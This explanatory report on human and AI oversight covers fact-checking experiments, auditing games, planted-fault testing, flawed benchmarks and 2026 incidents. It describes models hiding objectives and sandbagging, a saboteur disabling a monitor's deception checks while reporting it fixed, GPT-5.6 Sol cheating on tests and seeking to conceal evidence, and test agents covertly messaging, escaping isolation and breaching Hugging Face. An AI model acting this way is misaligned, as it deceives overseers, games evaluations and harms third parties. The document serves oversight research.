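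The overseers were 475 people recruited online and screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. They could search the web. An AI fact-checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task by splitting each sentence into claims, searching for evidence, selecting quotations, explaining its reasoning and giving a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and on average about 33 of the runs produced output in a usable format. The most common verdict became its answer, and the share of usable runs that agreed became its confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 usable runs gave the verdict "accurate", the AI's answer was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

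Whenever the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote of the human raters replaced its verdict. This happened for 280 sentences.

| | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence deciding the 280 | 91.3% | 84.5% |

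The combination beat both the AI and the people because people, though worse than the AI overall, were better on the sentences it found doubtful. But only about 111 of the roughly 236 errors the AI made alone were among those 280 sentences. No person looks at the other 125 or so, which make up about three quarters of the remaining errors even in the best version.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, and they acknowledge that they did not test it on others. The gain could be smaller on new sentences.

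### Evidence without a conclusion

The researchers then tested which parts of the AI's work to show the raters. They compared nine forms of help with no help, using separate groups of about 72 people. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences for three of the groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
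| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure in each row can be calculated from the other two and the AI's accuracy on these sentences.) Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, which shows over-reliance. They agreed with about 55% of its wrong verdicts, whereas raters who had not seen those verdicts reached the same wrong conclusion 38.5% of the time. Raters still over-relied on the AI when they were also shown its confidence, and when they were shown only its verdict and confidence.

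Showing raters search results together with quotations was the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. Search results alone made almost no difference. Two opposing AI arguments didn't significantly help either, perhaps because the text was so long that raters ignored it.

Quotations probably helped because they can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. The software guaranteed that each quotation appeared word for word on the cited page. A rater who reads that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day can compare this with the sentence she is checking. If the AI adds an explanation, she can accept its comparison instead of making her own, and on these sentences the AI's comparison was wrong about 40% of the time. AI-written research questions did not help the non-experts in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, who still had to find and interpret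 the evidence themselves.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this account in *Show me the evidence*. They gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong, with two evidence documents they could click to open. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. People who trusted the AI more also said they used the evidence less.

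Yet explanations did not make these people significantly more likely to accept wrong verdicts. They accepted 36% of them without an explanation, 39% with one that justified the verdict, and 32% with one that described why the AI was uncertain. This may differ from the DeepMind result because Warren and colleagues let people choose "do more research" instead of deciding whether the claim was true. Evidence can also mislead people, as when some participants, who were not shown the names of the sources, treated the presence of statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

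Warnings and money did little to prevent over-reliance in the DeepMind experiment. Every group that received the AI's help read that it could be misleading. In a follow-up, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

The benefit of evidence also disappeared as the raters gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided individual accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer significantly improved accuracy on the doubtful sentences, and the AI's full output, including its confidence, reduced it from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practice also casts doubt on the 91.3% in the first table, because the people who saw evidence for that test could have taken part in earlier rounds, while the unaided raters they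 were compared with came from the first round. In the later round, the combined system reached 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it.

### An adviser that knows when it is wrong

The AI's confidence did not help the DeepMind raters on the 280 doubtful sentences. This may be because it was between 50% and 62% on all of them, so it could hardly separate the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones.

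Li and Steyvers varied how informative a simulated AI assistant's confidence was. Their 110 participants watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and judged which of four colours was most common. They stated their confidence, saw the assistant's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. Each person did this 100 times with one of five assistants.

| AI's accuracy | AUC of AI's confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice | Predicted with ideal use of advice |
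|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The first four assistants were equally accurate, but people did better with those whose confidence was more reliably lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The fifth was less accurate, but people did as well with it as with the best of the other four.

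The last column uses a formula that Li and Steyvers derived for a person who adopts the AI's answer whenever its confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than she is. The formula assumes that she is equally likely to be right on every trial. Her final accuracy is her own accuracy times the share of trials on which she keeps her answer, plus the AI's accuracy times the share of its right answers that she adopts. With the second assistant, she would keep her own answer on 17% of the trials where the AI was right and 51% of those where it was wrong, or 29% of all trials. She would adopt the other 83% of the AI's right answers, so her accuracy would be 0.55 × 0.29 + 0.66 × 0.83, or about 71%.

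The improvement depends on whether the AI is more confident when it is right. The first assistant was as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. People who used it scored 67%, about what they would have scored by accepting all its answers. But they saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could discover that its confidence was uninformative. An overseer without ground truth could not discover this, and might trust the AI most when it was confidently wrong. A model's accuracy is not a sure guide to how informative its confidence is, either. Across 102 versions of older language models on a reading test, the two were strongly but imperfectly correlated (0.84).

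Routing by confidence is riskier still, because people never see the confident answers. The DeepMind fact-checker's confidence measured how consistently its repeated runs reached the same verdict. If a false claim dominated the search results, most runs might find it and reach the same wrong verdict. On the test sentences, its confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, but the researchers knew this only because they had the correct verdicts.

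Suppose the same system moved to a new subject, where the accuracy of its confident verdicts fell from 92% to 80% but its confidence stayed the same. It would still send people 280 sentences, but the errors among the verdicts they didn't review would rise from about 125 to 328. An organisation could detect this by having specialists check a random sample of the confident verdicts. In a sample of 100, they should find about 8 errors on the old subject and 20 on the new one. The original raters would do this check poorly, since even their majority vote was right on only about 82% of the sentences the AI was confident about.

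### Asking experts only what they can rule out

If no specialist can judge a whole answer, each may still be able to reject part of it. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but still be sure that it is not a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such judgments.

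The method needs questions with a fixed number of options, K, each belonging to a different expert's field. For each question, the organisation picks one of the K experts at random and asks whether the answer lies in her field. If she says yes, the organisation has the right answer. If she says no, it has a complementary label, which is an option known to be wrong.

An AI that answers correctly never picks the option the expert has ruled out. An AI that answers wrongly picks it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the expert's option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. If q is the share of complementary labels for which the AI avoided the ruled-out option, the estimate of its accuracy is

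A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Suppose there are four options and 100 complementary labels, and the AI avoids the ruled-out option 90 times. Then q is 0.90, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.90 − 2, or 70%. The AI picked the ruled-out option 10 times, and each wrong answer had a one in three chance of matching that option, so the AI probably gave about 30 wrong answers.

The estimate is less precise than one from the same number of full answers. Matching the precision of n full answers takes n(1 + (K − 2)/A) complementary labels, or about 386 in place of 100 in this example. With 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time, it would take 7,100. Yin and colleagues also show how to combine complementary labels with any available full answers, which gives a more precise estimate than either alone.

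The formula assumes that the experts are right and that the wrong option they reject is random. If 5 of the 100 rejections ruled out the correct answer, the AI would pick a rejected option about 13 times, and its estimated accuracy would fall from 70% to 61%. Letting experts answer only easy cases would be a more dangerous mistake, because they would then mostly reject options that the AI would not have picked anyway. If this halved the number of exposed errors to 5, the estimate would rise to 85%.

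Yin and colleagues generated the labels from the known answers to existing test questions. No cardiologist or other specialist took part, so the study did not test how often experts make such mistakes. The method also estimates how many answers are wrong without identifying most of them. In the example, 20 of the 30 wrong answers would not be found.

### Which designs show overseers their weak points

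Of these designs, a critic comes closest to showing an overseer what she has missed, because it points out a particular fault that she can examine. But the critic only helps if she can tell real faults from invented ones. Quotations give her better grounds for a verdict, but don't show her when those grounds are insufficient. If an adviser's confidence is informative, she can use it to decide when to doubt the adviser, but it doesn't necessarily show her when to doubt her own judgment.

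Routing was designed only to raise accuracy, but it may also show where people are more likely to be wrong. In the first DeepMind round, the raters' majority vote was right on 71% of the sentences where the AI had low confidence, compared with about 82% of the others, so the sentences that were harder for the AI were also harder for people. An organisation could send these sentences to trained fact-checkers, or at least tell the raters that people often get them wrong.

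It is unknown whether the raters sensed this themselves. They stated their confidence in every verdict, but Jain and colleagues did not analyse it. The researchers also asked raters to avoid the answer "can't confidently assess" and counted it as a mistake. This makes sense for comparing accuracy, but it penalises raters who admit their limits. Warren and colleagues let participants ask for more research, and participants did so for 64% of the AI's wrong verdicts and 27% of its right ones. Their doubts were informative, though they still accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts.

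Partitioned supervision requires no more knowledge than experts should have, but it depends on them recognising the limits of that knowledge. A cardiologist who has never heard of a rare heart disease may rule out heart disease as firmly as one who has ruled it out correctly.

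## Testing and training overseers with faults whose answers are known

A hospital's ordinary files would not reveal how often its cardiologists wrongly rule out heart disease, but it could find out by giving them cases whose diagnosis it already knows. Ding and colleagues observe that if an organisation records only whether a reviewer accepted each output, nobody can later tell which outputs she examined and which she accepted without checking. If the organisation plants faults in the outputs, it can count the ones reviewers miss because it knows where they are. If reviewers catch 15 of 20, the organisation learns that they missed a quarter before an accident happens.

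### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a fault in a language model and asked four teams of researchers to find it. They call this kind of exercise an auditing game. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases in the reward models used for RLHF, such as a supposed preference for answers that end by recommending a film. They then trained it to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

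According to *When AI Snitches*, a blog post by the software company Maxim AI, three teams had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. Only the first three teams found the hidden objective.

The successful teams found the invented documents in the training data. They searched the data, tried to provoke the model into revealing its fault, and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The United Nations University (UNU) considers the autoencoders a key factor. The fourth team could only question the model, which had learnt not to reveal its fault. The team's failure suggests that conversation alone is a weak test of such a model, although the team may also have been unlucky or less skilled.

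The successful teams also had help that a real auditor might lack, since the training data described the fault in plain English. If a developer's raters accidentally taught a model to flatter people, there would probably be no document about it.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from a different base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and tried two of the original methods on it. The first, which has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, had revealed information about the original model's biases in 1.2% of attempts. The second, which has the model continue a passage that discusses the assistant in the third person, had done so in 11.4%. Both revealed almost nothing about the rebuilt model once it had learnt to conceal its objective. An auditor who trusted the second method because it had worked on the original model would have missed the same fault in the rebuilt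 one.

An autoencoder feature responded when the rebuilt model exploited a bias, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped an audit team.

People cannot play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents that could start afresh each time. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the original game in 13% of runs, and in 42% when another layer of AI pooled the findings of many runs. Single agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, much as the people in Recchia and colleagues' experiment stuck with GPT-4's answers. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so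 the success rates may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar model.

### Auditors who cleared the wrong model

A game can also test how confident auditors are. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, had one team prepare five models and another decide which were sandbagging, meaning that they concealed their abilities during tests. Two of the models were sandbagging: Cedar imitated a much weaker model on most tasks unless its input contained a secret password, and Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three were benign, but two of them had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

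The auditors first played a trial game with simpler models. They caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. They learnt these results before the main game began.

| Model | Truth | Auditors' belief that it was sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
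| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, which allowed 160 hours of work, the auditors classified only Oak correctly. They wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They were more suspicious of the sandbagger in only two of the six possible pairings of a sandbagger with a benign model. The rules probably led them to exaggerate, because winning required at least 90% on every sandbagger and at most 50% on every benign model, but this does not explain why they recommended Cedar.

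The model Yew was a copy of a weak model, padded to look larger. The auditors already had the weak model for comparison, but they expected Yew to be more capable, so they took its ordinary mistakes for signs of sandbagging.

The trial was a poor guide partly because the other team had learnt from it too. In the trial, that team trained sandbaggers on examples written by a model told to do badly, and some of their mistakes looked deliberate. For the main game, it trained them to reproduce a real weaker model's mistakes, which looked natural.

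The auditors did have evidence against Cedar. They had trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect signs of deception in each model's internal activity, and Cedar's probe scores were high across many tasks. To test the probes, they told the models to underperform and checked whether the scores rose. This correctly led them to discard a probe that did not work on Oak. But they remained unsure whether the probes that passed would also detect sandbagging that nobody had requested, so they gave those probes little weight.

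In a second, 80-hour phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its performance so much that the auditors changed their minds about Cedar. The same method would have raised Oak's score on hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, but they ran out of time to try it. In the end, they judged two of the five models correctly.

An audit at Anthropic went much better with easier targets. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work but did not train them to hide it. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of them disabled the monitor's checks for deception and reported that the monitor was fixed. An AI agent tested these models and two benign ones in about 2,100 conversations, and a human auditor used the results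 to correctly identify all five within two hours. The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two was hard to spot among so many conversations. The auditor found that evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations himself.

This result supports confidence in the audit only for saboteurs that do not hide. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose testing the audit on models that conceal their aims or recognise when they are being evaluated.

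### Threats inserted into luggage scans

Airports plant faults in screeners' everyday work through threat image projection, in which software occasionally adds a stored image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* describes the feedback screeners get. A screener sees one message if she finds the planted image and another if she doesn't find it in time. If she raises the alarm over a bag with no planted image, she sees a message that nothing was planted, but only a search of the bag can show whether it contains a real threat.

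Many countries require such a system. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must attend remedial training. Real threats are so rare that an airport could not judge a screener by how many she found.

The planted images can also show when screeners' performance drops. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted images after ten minutes. Their hit rate fell by 2% at first and then faster as the shift continued. An employer could use such data to schedule breaks, whether or not screeners notice their attention slipping.

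Screeners who get better at finding planted threats may not find more real ones. Planted images could help by making threats less rare, since people miss a larger share of rare targets, as Epping and colleagues' students did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes separate experiments on whether planted targets help people find rare ones, and whether the benefit extends to targets with different features. The second question matters more for AI oversight, because an organisation can plant only faults that somebody has thought of.

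Planted faults must also look like real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that some projected images contain visual artefacts or show implausible scenes, which could make the system less effective. If a planted gun has an odd outline, a screener may learn to look for odd outlines, and her score would then overstate how well she finds real guns. Bugs that a person inserts into AI-written code could be recognizable in a similar way, for instance by a change in style.

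### Estimating how many faults remain

Planted faults can also help estimate how many real ones reviewers have missed. Suppose an organisation plants 20 faults in a program, and reviewers find 15 of them, or 75%, along with 12 real ones. If they also caught 75% of the real ones, there were 12 / 0.75 = 16 real faults, and four remain. The organisation then removes the five planted faults that nobody found.

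This estimate is rough even if the assumption holds. Finding 15 of 20 planted faults is consistent with a true catch rate of about 53% to 89%, which would put the number of real faults between about 14 and 23.

A second method uses two reviewers who work separately, and needs no planted faults. Suppose one finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the faults the first one found. If she also found half of all the faults, there are 30 in total. Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so five would remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

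Both estimates can be badly wrong without anyone being able to tell from the counts. The seeding method underestimates how many faults remain when real faults are harder to find than planted ones. In each row below, reviewers find 15 of 20 planted faults and 12 real ones, so the organisation estimates that four real faults remain.

| Share of real faults that reviewers catch | Real faults | Estimated real faults | Faults that remain |
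|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 50% | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| 25% | 48 | 16 | 36 |

On average, the estimate is roughly the true total multiplied by the catch rate for real faults and divided by the catch rate for planted ones.

These catch rates can differ greatly. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and had an AI agent investigate each model repeatedly. In 64 runs per behaviour using only ordinary chat, the agent identified a behaviour related to animal welfare 60 times and a tendency to defer to users 17 times. If a developer measured the agent's catch rate on the first behaviour, but the real faults in its model were as hard to find as the second, it would estimate little more than a quarter of the true number of faults.

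The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded in up to 87% of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and hardly at all once those models had been trained more strongly to conceal the behaviour. Some tools that helped with the easier models made the agent worse on the harder ones. A developer that chose its tools by testing them on easy planted faults could therefore weaken its audits of real models.

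The two-reviewer method fails when the reviewers have the same blind spots. If the program in the example contained another 30 faults that neither reviewer could recognise, their lists would not change. They would still estimate that five faults remained, when the true number was 35. If neither reviewer had heard of timing attacks, for example, the estimate would leave out every fault of that kind.

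The estimate can be far too low even if each reviewer has some chance of finding every fault. Suppose a program contains 20 easy faults, each of which either reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones, each of which either finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 18 easy faults and four hard ones. About 17 of these are found by both, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of about 29 faults, of which the reviewers have found about 27, so they would conclude that only two remain, when about 33 do. The formula fails here because the same faults are hard for both reviewers, even though neither influences the other.

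Different kinds of reviewers may also share such difficulties. In the DeepMind experiment, the sentences that an AI fact-checker found doubtful were also harder for people. Two copies of one AI model would probably overlap even more. Ding and colleagues cite research in which AI judges' verdicts were highly consistent when repeated but severely biased by the order of the answers. If two such reviewers each reported 20 faults and shared 19, the formula would estimate a total of 21 faults, the same number they had already found between them.

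The estimates can also be too high, for example if the planted faults are unusually hard to find or the two reviewers concentrate on different parts of the program. For AI output, they seem more likely to be too low, because people tend to plant faults they know how to find, and training on reviewers' approval may already have removed the faults that reviewers notice. An organisation would be safer treating either estimate as a minimum. It could also plant faults that its reviewers have missed before, or have a separate team design new ones, as Taylor and colleagues did.

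### Practice with feedback

An organisation can use known answers for training as well as testing. Weather forecasters who give a 70% chance of rain find out the next day whether it rained, and after many such forecasts they can see whether it rained about 70% of the time. Calibration training gives people in other fields similar practice. They answer questions, state their confidence in each answer and see the right answer at once. Someone who learns that only 70% of her "90%" answers were right can lower her confidence next time. Planted bugs could give code reviewers the same kind of feedback.

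What people learn from training may depend on the questions they practise on. Suppose a reviewer practises on programs with simple bugs, judges 90% of them correctly and learns to report 90% confidence. She then moves on to harder programs and judges only 60% correctly. If she has learnt only her average success rate, she will still report 90%. She was well calibrated in training but is now overconfident by 30 percentage points, and more practice with simple bugs would not correct this.

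Practice would transfer better if the overseer learnt to recognise what makes a program hard for her, such as an unfamiliar encryption routine. To learn this, she needs to practise on hard programs, including some that she gets wrong. Even then, she may see no warning sign in a program whose fault she has no concept of. The hardest cases are also difficult to include, because somebody must already know the answer to give quick feedback.

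Other kinds of feedback can change what people do without improving their self-assessment. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports an experiment from August 2026 in which 704 people practised on ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. During practice, most could use an AI assistant, which gave the complete answer only if asked. After each problem, some participants received a short AI-written note on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice about their understanding. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer the more help they had requested, and one group had both the notes and the reduced points.

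| Condition during practice | Problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | not applicable | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and notes | 13% | 67% |
| AI and reduced points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, notes and reduced points | 10% | 64% |

The notes roughly halved the odds that a participant would ask for the complete answer to a problem (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of answering a test question correctly by about half (odds ratio 1.51). Both results were only just significant in one-sided tests. The reduced points had no significant effect on either outcome.

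Participants also predicted their test scores and rated their confidence in each answer. Neither the accuracy of their predictions nor the AUC of their confidence differed significantly between conditions. This is not very surprising, because the notes described how people used the assistant, not whether their confidence was justified. Each person also answered only six test questions, so the measures were crude and could have missed a small improvement.

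The experiment involved learners, and the researchers had checked beforehand that the assistant gave correct numbers, so the experiment did not test whether people could catch an AI's mistakes. Similar notes might persuade reviewers to do more of their own checking, but that alone would not show their manager that they had learnt where their checks fail. To find out, she could plant a kind of fault that was absent from their training and see whether they were less confident about the outputs that contained it.

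## Evaluations in 2026 whose designers were wrong about their own tests

An organisation that tests its reviewers with planted faults relies on knowing the right answers. AI developers also rely on this when they measure a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that software marks automatically. In 2026, the organisations behind two leading benchmarks found that many of their answers or marking tests were wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic also learnt that models they were testing in supposedly sealed environments had broken into other organisations' computers.

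### Tests that rejected correct programs

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before it was repaired, and its fix must pass tests it isn't shown. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 to replace an earlier one in which some tests rejected correct fixes. Three expert engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

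OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that this review missed many flaws. The company audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required the repair to be written in a particular way. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the description did not mention, so a correct program that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests covered features that the description did not mention.

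The flaws remained in the benchmark for 18 months. OpenAI began to doubt the benchmark after the best score rose only six percentage points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Either models were improving more slowly or many of the remaining problems had no fair solution. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most 83.6%.

Models had seen some of the answers before they were tested. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description did not. The model had memorized it from the project's release notes. OpenAI then questioned one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. The leaked solutions partly offset the points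 lost to flawed tests, so the total scores looked plausible.

The audit was better at finding tests that reject correct repairs than tests that accept wrong ones. Lenient tests make problems easier to pass, so most of them would be among the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit. Lenient tests would matter more than overly strict ones to someone deciding whether to trust a model's code.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer leaked solutions. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, a later OpenAI audit found that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken too. The faults included overly strict tests, a problem OpenAI had already documented in the benchmark it abandoned.

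### Wrong answers to difficult mathematics

The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of exceptionally hard maths problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch completed the main set of 300 problems in February 2025 and added 50 even harder ones that June. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked them, and in June Epoch published the result, which *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists as 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350.

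By the time of the notice, the main set had been complete for 14 months and the harder set for ten. Errors can last this long in a very hard benchmark because a problem with a wrong answer key looks like a problem that models cannot solve. When a model's answer differs from the key on a question that takes a mathematician several days, most people would assume that the model is wrong. Epoch might have caught some errors earlier by asking a second mathematician to solve each problem without seeing the answer, but this would have been expensive. Looking for problems where several models gave the same "wrong" answer would cost less, although the models could also share a mistake.

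### Three measurements of one model

METR usually measures a model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. The measured horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

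| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR could have published only the first figure, which followed the usual method, but it gave all three and said that none was a robust measurement. Even the lowest figure could be too high, because any cheating that METR did not detect would still count as success.

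METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. This evidence is weaker than a direct measurement because a trend cannot rule out a sudden jump and other benchmarks can also be flawed. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to approve its post and warned against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

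### When a model recognises a test

METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about METR's test environment. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, limits what good behaviour in a test can show, because a model might behave well only when it recognises the test.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests for some kind of misbehaviour and sees none. If the model always behaves well in tests it recognises, only the tests it mistakes for real use are evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

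| Share of tests the model recognises | Informative tests | Misbehaviour rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | above 0.3% |
| 90% | 100 | above 3% |
| 99% | 10 | above 26% |
| 100% | 0 | none |

The developer sees 1,000 clean results in every row and cannot tell from them which row applies. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test, but it may also recognise one without saying so. A model with evaluation awareness is not necessarily deceptive. It may behave just as well outside tests, but the tests alone cannot confirm this.

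GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this, because it meant OpenAI would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they might have learnt to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

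The worry is well founded, but the reassurance is weaker, because a developer that catches open misbehaviour may still miss the hidden kind. METR acknowledges that a traditional test before release cannot settle whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. (Anthropic gave six METR employees access of roughly this kind in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.)

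### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Developers test a model's hacking skills with some of its usual safeguards switched off to find out what it can do, so they rely on the test environment to keep it away from real computers. OpenAI believed the environment it used for such tests was isolated. It also intended the AI agents in a test called ExploitGym to have no contact with one another, but they used a shared store of software packages as a message board. In July, agents from these tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

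In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists several earlier signs that the isolation had failed.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw an example of both at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the package store during a test | Staff traced a security alert to the test and the message board, but advised that the test need not stop |
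| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff found that agents had controlled it, took it offline and blocked the routes they had used |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Nothing; OpenAI had resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to investigate and connect the agents to Hugging Face |

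Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that their own agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack.

Some people at OpenAI had known for weeks that agents could communicate and reach the internet. But in early July, partly because of poor communication within the company, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI said more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered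 an earlier response".

On 26 June, the day agents first took control of the package store, METR praised OpenAI's extensive monitoring of the models its staff were using internally. The praise did not cover monitoring of models in tests, so anyone who took it as a verdict on OpenAI's monitoring in general would have been misled.

OpenAI asked outside researchers to examine the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal start of the period they examined, although nearly all their data came from 7 July or later.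 They did not assess how OpenAI handled the incident, so the account of its missed warnings comes from OpenAI's own report.

Wijk and colleagues were unusually open about the weaknesses of their own check. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that the attacking agents had falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were all small, obvious trials, but they noted that subtler ones would be harder to detect.

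### Anthropic's tests and the open internet

OpenAI announced its role in the attack on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest in April, in which its models gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic found all three by 24 July, told the companies it could reach on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

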